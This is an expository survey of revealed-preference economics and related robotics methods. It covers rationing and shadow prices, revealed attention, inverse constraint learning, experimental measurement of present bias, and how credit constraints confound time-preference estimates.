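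Neary and Roberts (1980), in *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*, built a general method on this equivalence. They treat a rationed household as an unrationed one facing shadow prices, which they call virtual prices. They also raise its income by the ration times the gap between the shadow price and the posted price. Here the gap is 1 and the ration is 4, so her income rises from 12 to 16. When she has 24 to spend and takes (4, 20), the shadow price is 20/4 = 5 and her adjusted income is 24 + 4 × 4 = 40. The ration is still 4, but the rise in the shadow price from 2 to 5 shows that it constrains her more as she gets richer.

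Deaton and Muellbauer (1981) explain in *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands* that earlier theory described rationed households only near the point where the ration begins to bind. They use a newer method to study people who cannot find work. An unemployed person has more leisure than she wants, and the shadow price of that leisure is the wage at which she would freely choose not to work. Economists can then estimate a single utility function from the purchases of people with and without jobs, but only if they know which households face the limit.

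Rations are usually upper limits, and people can leave part of them unbought. Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, objects that Neary and Roberts treat rations as quantities a household must consume. An economist has to solve the household's whole problem to find out which limits bind, and then no longer needs shadow prices. Podkaminer also gives cases in which the equations for the shadow prices have many solutions or none. The objection is serious for anyone forecasting the effect of a new ration, but it matters less to an observer who already knows that a household took its full ration and wanted more.

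Even an observer who knows about a limit cannot calculate its shadow price without the utility function, which is what the observer is trying to find. If the observer knows about the ration of 4 and assumes that the person would spend some fixed share of her income on x if free, her choice of (4, 8) shows only that the share is at least a third. The shadow price could be 1 or anything higher. Knowing about the ration therefore gives the observer a range of possible shares instead of the wrong answer of exactly a third. To narrow the range, the observer needs a budget on which the ration does not bind, such as the one where x cost 2 and she spent exactly half her income on it.

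### Options the shopper never noticed

People also pass over available things they could afford because they don't notice them. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a person who picks the best of the options she considers. The observer sees what was available and what she chose, but not which options she considered. Without some assumption about her attention, the observer can infer nothing about her preferences, since she may have ignored everything except what she chose.

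They assume that removing an option a person has not noticed does not change which other options she considers. They call a pattern of attention that meets this condition an attention filter. The condition holds for a person who compares only the three cheapest suppliers, and for one who reads only the first page of search results. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) regard a condition of this kind as fundamental to inattention. It does not always hold, however, because removing an overlooked product might make a crowded shelf easier to scan and lead a shopper to notice another product.

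When the condition holds, the observer can infer preferences from how choices change when an option is removed. Suppose a shopper chooses x, but switches to something else after the shop withdraws y. What she considers must have changed, so she must have noticed y. Since she chose x anyway, she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that such comparisons, and chains of them, are all the observer can infer about her ranking from her choices under this condition.

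Their main example is a supermarket whose first aisle has room for two products. The shop's possible products, given names here, are tea, rice, oats and flour. The shopper prefers them in that order but visits only the first aisle. The shop puts oats and flour there whenever it has them, adds tea only if there is still room, and never puts rice and flour in the same aisle because both come in big boxes.

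When all four are in stock, she finds oats and flour in the first aisle and takes oats. If the flour runs out, rice replaces it and she takes rice. If the oats then run out too, tea replaces them and she takes tea. The first switch shows that she prefers oats to flour, and the second that she prefers rice to oats. So she prefers rice to flour, although she never buys rice when the shop has flour. An observer who assumed that she saw everything would conclude that she prefers flour to rice. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule that ranks one option above another if people sometimes choose the first when both are available and never choose the second. An observer who followed this rule would make the same mistake.

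The observer can separate attention from preference only when removing an option a person did not choose changes her choice. A perfectly consistent person never switches like this, so her choices reveal nothing about her preferences, since she may be following a ranking or may notice only the option she takes. Standard revealed preference theory avoids this conclusion by assuming that people notice every option. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest weaker substitutes for that assumption. Eye-tracking or an online shop's logs may show what the person looked at. Alternatively, the observer could assume that the person always considers at least two options, in which case her choices between pairs reveal her whole ranking.

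### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Robot designers face the same problem when a machine learns from people who follow unwritten rules. Inverse constraint learning infers those rules from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert obeying them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward doesn't. This reverses the risk in the rationing example, because any taste missing from the assumed reward will look like a limit.

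Much of this research builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). The paper assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, so the probability of a path rises exponentially with its value. Forbidding some paths makes the others more likely. The best constraint therefore rules out the paths with the greatest total probability, without ruling out any that the agent took.

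Suppose there are three ways across a room. Walking straight through the middle has a value of 0, going round the left −2, and going round the right −3. With nothing in the way, people take these paths 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Now suppose five people in a row go left. The chance of this is about 1 in 50,000 if nothing is forbidden and about 1 in 5 if the middle is, so the algorithm infers that something blocks the middle. Forbidding the right as well would make the five paths certain, even if nothing blocks the right. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the search as greedy, meaning that it starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the observed paths most likely. Without a rule for stopping, it would also forbid the right.

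Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from recordings of real people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. This is more convincing than the room example because the limit changed while people's tastes presumably did not. The later recordings alone could not have ruled out that people simply like to walk round the edge.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to learn constraints from fewer demonstrations than earlier work. They use the mathematical conditions for a best choice under a limit, which assign each limit a multiplier. The multiplier is the value of relaxing the limit slightly, and it is positive only if the limit binds. In the rationing example, it is positive whenever the shadow price is above the posted price. Their algorithm learns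 how a robot moves, simulates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treats the expert's avoidance of that behaviour as evidence of a constraint. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, and it needed no examples of unsafe behaviour. But the main version assumes the reward is known. If the expert had an unrecorded reason to avoid the higher-reward behaviour, the algorithm would report a limit that does not exist.

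### When the reward is unknown too

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the opposite case, in which the observer knows the limits and wants to infer the reward. They prove, as a counterpart to Neary and Roberts's result, that a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is reduced by a penalty, again the multiplier, on whatever the constraint restricts. The proof requires the agent to have a single best way to behave, as a Boltzmann-rational agent does.

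In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a limit, it takes the better action 88% of the time. When a rule caps that action at 75%, the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the cap calculates that the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, and predicts that the agent will still take the better action 75% of the time after the cap is removed. An observer who knows about the cap learns only that the difference is at least 1.1, as in the rationing example, where the person's share for x was at least a third.

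They show that the problem is general. Each constraint adds to the set of rewards that could explain the behaviour if it binds, and otherwise has no effect on that set. They also prove that a learned reward will produce the right behaviour under all other limits, and under small changes in how the world responds to actions, only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. With more than one state and no restriction on the form of the reward, the data never determine the reward that precisely. The data can do so if the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and if no combination of those features mimics the cost that the constraint restricts or the other changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged.

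### Limits that depend on who is acting

Even with the right reward, an algorithm may learn a different rule from the one the expert was following. A driver who wants to avoid hitting trees also avoids driving toward one too fast to brake or steer away. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that avoiding crashes and avoiding every situation in which a crash has become inevitable lead to the same behaviour, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rules. Given ideal data, the algorithm learns the second, broader rule.

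The size of that set depends on how the vehicle responds to its controls. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle, one with about twice the other's range of speed and steering control. For the agile car, the learned constraint was close to the obstacle itself. For the sluggish car, it covered a larger area, roughly the one that a separate calculation showed the car could not escape.

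A constraint learned from a very agile car is safe to give to a sluggish one, because it covers little more than the obstacle itself and the sluggish car's planner can work out its own margin. If the constraint were learned from the sluggish car instead, it would keep the agile car needlessly far from the obstacle. Observers of people can make a similar mistake. A household that cannot borrow may keep some cash back for emergencies, and an observer who treats the most it ever spends as its budget will underestimate what it can afford.

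### Different people under the same limit

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn rewards and constraints together by observing experts with different goals. If people with different goals all avoid the same place, a shared constraint is a more likely explanation than individual taste. The example of the hundred shoppers who all stop at 4 units relies on the same reasoning.

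In one simulation, two experts crossed a grid of 36 squares. One liked walking on grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm received ten paths from each expert, shuffled and unlabeled. It estimated which paths belonged together, fitted a reward to each group, and marked a square as forbidden if doing so made the recorded paths sufficiently more likely. It then repeated these steps with the improved estimates.

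The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither expert had visited, the same error as forbidding the right-hand way across the room. More paths would help reduce that error, but they would not distinguish a limit from a dislike that everyone shares. Two experts who were free to wade but hated getting wet could have left the same twenty paths. Observing people with different tastes helps only if they differ about the thing that the limit might forbid.

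### Changing the limit

The practical rule is to vary the limits while tastes stay fixed. How much this reveals depends on how far the limit moves. If the ration of x rises from 4 to 5 and the person takes the extra unit, the observer learns that the ration was binding, but not how much x she wants. If it rises to 7 and she stops at 6, the observer learns both. Raising it from 7 to 8 reveals nothing new.

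With machines, researchers can also vary the vehicle or where it starts and finishes. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the situations that every constraint forbids, which should leave something close to the obstacle. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the expert's next start and finish so that the new demonstration passes through places where the same constraint is still uncertain.

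The harder part of the rule to follow with people is keeping tastes fixed. Someone who has lived on a ration of 4 units for years may have stopped wanting more. If she still takes 4 after the ration ends, the observer will conclude that the ration never limited her.

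## Measuring present bias

Experimenters measure present bias by delaying both options equally and seeing how much a person's answer changes, much as an observer can test whether a ration binds by changing only the ration. Estimating β from that change requires further assumptions, and much of the disagreement about present bias is over whether those assumptions hold.

### Price lists

A price list is a column of choices between a fixed sum sooner and a rising sum later. It might offer 100 dollars today against 105 in a month, then against 110, 115 and so on. Most people take the 100 in the early rows and switch to waiting further down. The experimenter draws one row at random and pays whatever the participant chose there, so the participant has a reason to answer every row honestly. A second list moves both dates a month into the future.

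Suppose a woman's answers show that she values $100 today the same as $125 in a month, and $100 in one month the same as $110 in two. If her utility is linear, so that every extra dollar is worth the same to her, the first comparison gives 100 = βδ × 125, so βδ is 0.8. In the second comparison, β applies to both sums and cancels out, leaving 100 = δ × 110, so δ is 0.91. Dividing 0.8 by 0.91 gives a β of 0.88.

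A real list is less exact. If its rows are 5 dollars apart, the observer knows only that she switched between 120 and 125 dollars on the first list and between 105 and 110 on the second, so her β could be anything from 0.84 to 0.92. Some people also give answers that no β and δ can explain, such as switching more than once on the same list. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, report that 10 to 50% of subjects in standard price-list experiments do this.

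Linear utility is also a strong assumption. If the woman's utility from a payment is its square root, her first answer implies a βδ of √100/√125, or 0.89, and her second implies a δ of 0.95, so her β is 0.94. In that case, assuming linear utility exaggerated both her impatience and her present bias. But the assumption could not have made her look present-biased if she wasn't, because if β is 1 and her circumstances stay the same, she will ask for the same later sum on both lists, whatever the shape of her utility.

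One remedy is to have people also choose from a list of gambles, and use their caution about risk to estimate how curved their utility is. When Andersen and colleagues did this in Denmark in 2008, their estimate of the annual discount rate fell from 25% to 10%. But the correction works only if the curvature that makes people avoid gambles also makes them want to spread money over time. Andreoni and Sprenger measured both kinds of curvature in the same students and found no relationship between them.

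### Convex time budgets

Andreoni and Sprenger's own solution was to let people divide the money between the two dates. In a convex time budget, a person chooses any pair of payments that satisfies

(1 + r)cₜ + cₜ₊ₖ = m,

where cₜ is the payment on the sooner date t, cₜ₊ₖ is the payment k days later, r is the interest she earns by waiting, and m is what she gets if she takes everything later. A price list offers only the two ends of this line. Someone with curved utility would rather have some money on each date, and the point she picks shows how strongly she feels about that.

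Suppose her utility from a payment c is c^α/α, where an α of 1 means linear utility and a lower α means more curvature. At her best split, moving a little more money from one date to the other gains her nothing. This is the first-order condition, and if the sooner date is today it works out as

(cₜ/cₜ₊ₖ)^(α − 1) = βδᵏ(1 + r).

β does not affect the split when both dates are in the future. The experimenter can therefore estimate α from how the split responds to the interest rate, δ from how it responds to the length of the delay, and β from how it changes when the sooner date becomes today.

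Suppose a woman has an m of 18 dollars. When both dates are in the future and waiting earns nothing, she takes 9 on each, so δ is 1. When waiting earns 25%, she takes 6.40 sooner and 10 later. The ratio is 0.64, which is 1.25 to the power −2, so α is 0.5 and her utility is the square root again. When the sooner date is today and waiting still earns 25%, she takes about 7.16 today and 9.06 later, a ratio of 0.79, and only a β of 0.9 fits. Curvature no longer distorts the estimate because we have already estimated it from her other choices.

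Andreoni and Sprenger gave 97 students in San Diego 45 of these budgets, with interest rates from zero to more than 1,000% a year. They took unusual care to make sooner and later payments equally certain and easy to collect. Every payment, including those due the same day, came by cheque to the student's campus mailbox. Each student got two cheques whatever they chose, addressed both envelopes themselves, and was given a professor's business card to use if a cheque failed to arrive. These precautions matter because a person who doubts that the later payment will come, or expects trouble collecting it, will look present-biased even if she is only being careful.

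The students' estimated β was 1.004, so on average they showed no present bias. Earlier research had suggested a value of around 0.7. One weakness of the method is that about 70% of the choices were at one end of the budget line, and 36 students never split a budget. For those students, the method gives little more information than a price list. However, it does seem to predict better than price lists. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, found that convex budgets and paired price lists fitted the choices used to estimate them equally well, but that convex budgets were significantly better at predicting new choices.

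### Do dated payments measure patience?

A β of 1 estimated from choices about money may not reflect how people discount utility. However impatient she is, someone who can borrow and save freely should choose whatever leaves her with the most money, which economists call arbitrage. If her bank lends and pays interest at 1% a month, she would switch at 101 dollars on both price lists, and the observer would calculate a δ of 0.99 and a β of 1 even if her true β were 0.5.

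*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) found that more than 60% of the studies it surveyed used choices between payments on different dates.

Experiments suggest that most people don't bother to arbitrage small sums. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, tested this with students who all had accounts at the same bank, which made instant transfers to and from the laboratory. At zero interest, students with savings accounts should take all the money early, but students did so in only 43% of choices. At the highest rates, above 25% for four weeks, they should take it all later, but in about a fifth of choices they didn't. A third of the students behaved as arbitrage predicts. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, found similar behavior in Kenya. Most of their subjects with substantial savings sometimes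 took part of the money early even when waiting four weeks earned more than 100%.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to narrow bracketing, or making each decision on its own rather than as part of a long-term financial plan. They also found that wording affected students' choices. Some students chose when to receive money from the laboratory and others chose when to pay money to it, although the sums were equivalent. At zero interest, 75% of the first group took everything early, but only 14% of the second group made the matching choice to pay everything late. The pooled data showed present bias, which seemed largest among students who had received an advance and were choosing when to repay it, though the estimate for that group alone was imprecise.

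These experiments are good evidence that most people's answers don't simply reflect a market interest rate, but weaker evidence that the answers measure how people discount utility. A student who keeps the experiment separate from her other finances may still spend the money weeks after it arrives. Arbitrage gives no reason for her answer to depend on whether she is paying or receiving.

### Choosing when to work

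Tedious work can't be banked like money, so Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used it to measure present bias in *Working Over Time*. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley to transcribe blurry Greek letters and play short games of Tetris over seven weeks. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At one rate, each task done in week 2 removed half a task from week 3, and at another it removed one and a half. In week 2, with the work now due, participants faced the same choices again. A random draw then determined which of their allocations they had to carry out. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in week 7, so their pay didn't depend on when they worked.

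With unpleasant work, present bias means doing less now and leaving more for later. The 80 people in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2, but when the week came they chose 24.1, or 9% fewer. To convert this into β, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the number of tasks raised to some power, and estimated the power at 1.59 from how people responded to the exchange rates. The resulting β of 0.89 depends on that power, because a given bias makes people postpone less work when each added task increases the unpleasantness more steeply. If the power were 2, the same shift would imply a β of about 0.82.

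The same people also divided cash between dates and received any immediate payment on the spot. Their β for cash was 0.97. If arbitrage explains why it was so close to 1, their long-run discount rate for cash should be close to a bank's interest rate. But Andreoni and colleagues calculate annual rates of about 87% for cash and 5% for work.

In experiments that use work tasks, participants can also adjust what they do outside the experiment. Someone who transcribes more Greek on Monday might put off her laundry, so her total effort that day may change less than the experimenter thinks. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but set it aside.

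### Depending on delay and changing one's mind

A pair of price lists shows whether a person, asked on a single day, becomes more willing to wait when both options are further off, while a revised work plan shows whether she changes her mind as the date approaches. The economist Yoram Halevy published a paper in 2015 on separating these two effects.

Delay-dependent answers and reversed plans can each occur without the other. The woman who was short of cash took 100 today but expected to wait once her wages caught up, and she may do so. In that case, her answers depended on delay, but she never reversed a plan. Another woman discounts at a constant rate each time she is asked, but her δ is 0.95 in January and 0.85 in February. In January she plans to wait in February for the 110, because it is worth 104.50 to her. In February it is worth only 93.50, so she takes the 100. She reversed her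 plan although her answers on any one day showed no present bias.

The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if the person uses the same function of delay to discount on every date. Cohen and colleagues list this condition among the assumptions of the standard model.

Augenblick and colleagues ran both tests with cash budgets of $20. On a single day, people allocated 54 cents more to the sooner payment when it was immediate than when it was three weeks away. When week 4 arrived, they allocated 47 cents more to that week than they had planned in week 1. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

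A change of plan is closer to what most observers care about, but it can also come from new information. One person may cut her work in week 2 because a friend is visiting unexpectedly. Across 80 people, such surprises should lead some to do more and others less, so the average drop of 2.5 tasks is better evidence of present bias than any one person's drop. Even the average could overstate present bias if people generally overestimate how much free time they will have.

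### How soon is now?

Andreoni and Sprenger's students had to wait until the end of the afternoon for a payment due "today". O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that delaying every payment removes present bias from the experiment, along with the differences in risk and trouble between payments. If β applies to everything later than now, it may already apply to a cheque that arrives at five o'clock.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with 494 people in Nairobi, who each made 48 convex budget choices. Participants were paid through M-Pesa, a mobile money service, and could withdraw the cash at a shop across the street. Payments due that day reached some participants as they left the session and others at the close of business. When payment was immediate, the estimates of β ranged from 0.90 to 0.92. When it was delayed by a few hours, participants discounted later payments by less than 1% relative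 to those due the same day. This fits the quasi-hyperbolic form well but is hard to reconcile with a smooth hyperbolic curve, which barely falls in an afternoon.

Immediacy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Berkeley subjects also got cash in hand and still had a β of 0.97. Part of the gap between the Nairobi and Berkeley estimates may come from how choices are converted to β. Making the sooner payment immediate raised its share of the budget by 2.8 percentage points in Nairobi, which Balakrishnan and colleagues describe as similar to the shift at Berkeley. But people in Nairobi split the money between the sooner and later payments in 60% of their choices, compared with 14% at Berkeley, which suggests that their utility is more curved. When utility is more curved, the same shift implies a lower β.

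The people in Nairobi might also have wanted money immediately because they were short of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no significant relationship between their estimates of present bias and measures of liquidity constraints, although experiments that vary people's finances test this explanation more directly.

### Predicting one's own effort

To measure naivety, an experimenter needs to know how much work each person wants to do on a future date, how much she predicts she will choose when that date comes, and how much she then chooses. Her prediction will match her eventual choice if she is fully sophisticated, and her original wish if she is fully naive.

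In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose, over seven weeks, how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants made choices about immediate work and future work, and predicted what they would choose later. They wanted 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood only 9 to 18% of their present bias, so they made predictions as if their β were about 0.97 or 0.98. For example, someone who wanted to do 50 tasks next week, but would choose 45 when the time came, would have predicted about 49.

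The timing of the question also affects the answer. People wanted to do 4 to 12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before, as if they expected to stay tired. An experimenter who asked about future work while people were fresh, and about immediate work once they were tired, would mistake this effect for present bias. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this mistake at Berkeley by having everyone do ten tasks of each kind before every decision. Paying people for accurate predictions creates another problem, because someone who will lose a bonus by doing less than they predicted has a new reason to do the work.

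It is less clear whether people recognise their present bias in hindsight. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, have registered an experiment that adds questions about past choices to Augenblick and Rabin's design. The experiment is due to run until June 2027.

### Demand for commitment

A sophisticated person may pay to restrict her own later choices, so economists often treat demand for commitment as a sign of present bias. In week 4 of the Berkeley experiment, people made a new work plan for the next two weeks, knowing that they would revise it in week 5. They could choose whether the early plan had a 90% or a 10% chance of being the one they had to carry out, rather than the revised one.

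When commitment was free, 59% chose to favour their early plan. This alone proves little, since people who didn't care might have split about evenly. But those who chose commitment had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the rest. Indifference would not produce that difference, which suggests that at least some people knew they would want to back out. This is compatible with the low awareness that Augenblick and Rabin measured, because even a slight suspicion is enough reason to accept a free commitment.

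When commitment cost 25 cents, 91% chose flexibility. But the stakes were low, because each task took just under a minute. Even the people who chose commitment were protecting themselves against postponing three or four minutes of work by a week.

A person who refuses a commitment device may still be present-biased. She may be naive about her bias and see no need for the device. She may foresee the problem but worry more about an exam or an illness that would make the plan hard to keep, or she may think the device too weak to hold her. An observer must rule out these explanations before concluding from her refusal that her plans are consistent.

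Accepting commitment is also ambiguous. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who buy snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper per snack. They may be protecting themselves from overeating, or they may wrongly predict each time that they won't want many. People may also accept an apparent commitment for the money. Savings that are hard to withdraw usually earn more interest, so they attract naive people who don't expect to want the money soon.

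### How well do the estimates agree?

The main estimates vary with the reward and with how soon "now" is.

| Experiment | What people allocated | When the immediate option arrived | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Sprenger | Money | By the end of the afternoon | 1.00 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money | At the close of business | Above 0.99 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | At once | 0.97 |
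| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money | At once | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Work | The same day | 0.89 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Work | At once | 0.83 |

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly with whether the reward was money. In studies that used money, the estimates also varied with the delay before the "current" payment. Imai and colleagues found modest signs of selective reporting, meaning that results showing present bias were more likely to be published than results showing none. Correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards. A separate meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) also found present bias on average.

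Food is a more tangible reward than money. Augenblick and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which people chose snacks in advance and then got a surprise chance to change their minds. Their choices were inconsistent over time. Andreoni and colleagues describe a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin that measured discounting with rice, ice cream and money. The three measures were correlated, but only the money measure predicted who would sign up for a savings account that restricted withdrawals.

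At Berkeley, a person's β for money had almost no correlation with her β for work. Andreoni and colleagues therefore advise measuring discounting with whatever the policy concerns, such as money for savings and effort for work. People also differ widely on the same measure. By one cut-off, 56% of the Berkeley subjects were present-biased about work, while 29% had the opposite bias and did more work on the day than they had planned. An observer who used the average β of 0.89 to correct everyone's choices would adjust the second group's choices in the wrong direction.

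## Telling a shortage of money from present bias

Most estimates of β from choices about money assume narrow bracketing. If a person has her rent and her next wage in mind when she answers, a shortage of cash can look like present bias. An observer who then used the estimated β to correct her choices would get her preferences wrong.

### What the answers measure

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, work out how such a person would answer. They begin with someone who has already arranged her spending over two periods as well as she can. If she saves one more dollar today, she gives up the utility of spending it, u′(c₀), where c₀ is what she spends today. Next period she has an extra 1 + r dollars, where r is the interest rate, and today she values each of them at δu′(c₁). Under her best plan the gain equals the loss, so

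u′(c₀) / (δu′(c₁)) = 1 + r.

The left side is her marginal rate of intertemporal substitution (MRS), which is how much more money she needs later to accept a little less now.

Suppose an experimenter then offers her a choice between a small payment today and a larger one next period, and she would spend whichever she chose when it arrived. She waits only if the later payment is more than MRS times the earlier one. Since her MRS equals 1 + r, she switches to the later payment when its return exceeds the interest rate she faces. The arbitrage argument in the last section required her to save the payment or borrow against it. Dean and Sautmann get the same result for someone who does neither, as long as she has planned her other spending well and keeps it in mind when she answers.

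In their example, utility is logarithmic, income is 3 in each of two periods and the interest rate is zero. A woman with a δ of 1 spends 3 in each period. A woman with a δ of 0.5 borrows 1, so she spends 4 now and 2 later. With log utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who spends c. The patient woman's MRS is therefore (1/3)/(1/3), or 1, and the impatient woman's is (1/4)/(0.5 × 1/2), which is also 1. Both switch to the later payment as soon as it exceeds the earlier one, so their answers to the experiment are identical. An observer who also knew each woman's spending and the utility function could calculate her δ.

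Few people can borrow and save as much as they like at one rate. Dean and Sautmann assume that the return on saving falls as a person saves more, and that the interest rate on loans rises as she borrows more. Her MRS then equals the return on the last dollar she saved, or the cost of the last dollar she borrowed. Suppose a woman can borrow 10 dollars at 5% and another 10 at 20%. If she has borrowed 5 dollars, her MRS is 1.05. If a bad week pushes her debt to 15 dollars, her MRS rises to 1.20, although her tastes have not changed.

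The result also holds for a present-biased person. Her β affects how much she saves, and so which interest rate she faces, but it does not appear directly in her answers. Its effect on her saving is also weakened, because she will spend only some share m of each extra dollar she carries into next week and save the rest. She discounts the part she will spend by βδ and the part she will save by only δ, so her effective discount factor is βδm + δ(1 − m). With a β of 0.8, a δ of 1 and an m of a quarter, her effective discount factor is 0.95.

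### Four accounts and what each predicts

An observer can test whether people answer in this way by checking whether their MRS changes with their finances. Dean and Sautmann compare their account, in which credit is limited and costly, with three alternatives.

| Account | Higher savings | Higher income | Urgent expense | Higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
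| Free borrowing and saving at one rate | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No borrowing or saving at all | No effect | Lower MRS | Higher MRS | Same as for income |
| Limited, costly credit | Lower MRS | Lower MRS | Higher MRS | Either |

When credit is limited and costly, a woman who has a good week saves part of the extra income, which lowers the return on her last dollar of savings and makes her more willing to wait. An illness, a theft or a damaged roof uses up her savings, which has the opposite effect. High spending could result from either kind of week. If she cannot borrow or save at all, her marginal rate of substitution still depends on her income and expenses, but not on savings, because she has none.

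Narrow bracketing and free credit give the same predictions, so an experimenter who finds no link between people's answers and their finances cannot conclude that the answers measure patience. The people may just have good access to credit.

### A thousand households in Bamako

Dean and Sautmann tested these predictions on 1,013 poor households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. In three consecutive weeks of 2012, the head of each household chose between various sums from 50 to 400 CFA francs immediately and 300 francs (about 60 US cents) in a week. The household head also chose from a second list, in which both payments came a week later than in the first. Interviewers recorded the household's income and spending each week, so Dean and Sautmann could compare the same household across weeks.

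In weeks when a household had $100 more income, its MRS was about 0.18 lower. For income that households could do little to control, such as rent from tenants or repayments of loans they had made, the drop was 0.41. This income is a better test because a household that needs money may work more, which would hide the effect of higher wages on patience. An urgent expense such as an illness or a theft raised the MRS by 0.28. Each extra $100 a household saved during a week lowered the MRS by 0.18, or by 0.39 when Dean and Sautmann allowed each household its own trend.

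These results contradict narrow bracketing and free credit, and the link with savings contradicts the idea that these households could not borrow or save at all. Households' MRS was also 0.20 higher for each additional $100 they spent in a week, and this link was strongest for food and other necessities. This suggests that high spending in Bamako more often reflected need than plenty. An observer who used spending to judge how well off a family was that week would often have been wrong.

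However, these effects are small compared with the average MRS of about 4.7. Even $100 of outside income, more than three times the median household's weekly income of $31, lowered the MRS by less than a tenth of the average. Week-to-week changes in money cannot explain why people wanted nearly five francs next week to give up one franc now. Dean and Sautmann suggest that some people may have doubted that the interviewer would return, or may have thought borrowing such a small sum was too much trouble. Another 238 people took the earlier payment every time, perhaps because they followed a rule or did not engage with the questions. The savings data are also weak because households were reluctant to reveal how much cash they held, so Dean and Sautmann had to estimate changes in savings by subtracting spending from income.

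### People who notice their finances but don't calculate

The Bamako results can be reconciled with those of Andreoni and colleagues, who concluded from their student participants' failure to arbitrage that money is a valid reward for measuring time preferences. A person can fail to calculate the best use of a payment and still feel less need for it when she has plenty of cash.

Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024), in *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, found both patterns in the same people. They gave randomly chosen participants in Nairobi a cash transfer worth about 12 weeks' income. Over the next six weeks, those participants were 29% more likely than the others to choose later payments, which narrow bracketing cannot explain. Alem and colleagues also offered everyone a locked savings account that paid interest through the same mobile money service as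 the experiment. Depositing money was financially the same as choosing a later payment, yet 48% of those who made deposits also turned down later payments that offered a higher return than the account.

Richer participants' answers followed their finances more closely than those of poorer participants, who seemed to bracket more narrowly. Among the poorer participants, those who chose later payments also tended to save more in the account. Alem and colleagues conclude that differences in people's answers can be a proxy for differences in their time preferences. This claim is weaker than saying the answers measure β, since a scale that always reads too high can still show who is heavier. The conclusion may also depend on where the experiment takes place, because in Bamako the answers of very poor households did respond to their finances.

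### When the answers still identify β

If a person brackets narrowly, the methods in the last section work as intended. They also work for someone whose need for money never changes, because the utility of an extra dollar is the same at both dates and cancels out. An observer would need information about a person's spending and circumstances, as well as her answers, to know that she fits either description.

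β can be identified even when people have no access to credit or savings. Each person then spends exactly what she earns, and lean weeks and good weeks balance out over many observations. Dean and Sautmann show that the average MRS between today and next week is then 1/(βδ), while the average MRS between next week and the week after is 1/δ. Dividing the second average by the first gives β. One person's answers on one day are not enough, because she might be having an unusually bad week.

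With limited, costly credit, an observer can at best learn whether present bias exists. Dean and Sautmann assume that finances are stable overall and that one week's shocks do not affect the next. They prove that if people are more patient, on average, when both dates are in the future, some of them must have a β below 1. The converse fails, because uncertainty about money can hide present bias. A woman who does not know how short of money she will be next week has a reason to want a payment then rather than later, since it could meet an urgent need and save her from borrowing at a high rate. This can cancel out the extra patience that present bias would produce.

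In Bamako, 70 to 76% of people gave the same answer on both lists each week, and the rest split fairly evenly between greater and lesser patience. On Dean and Sautmann's account, this is no evidence that people were free of present bias. Adding more payment dates would not help, because a person's trade-off between today and two weeks from now follows from her trade-offs over each of the two weeks.

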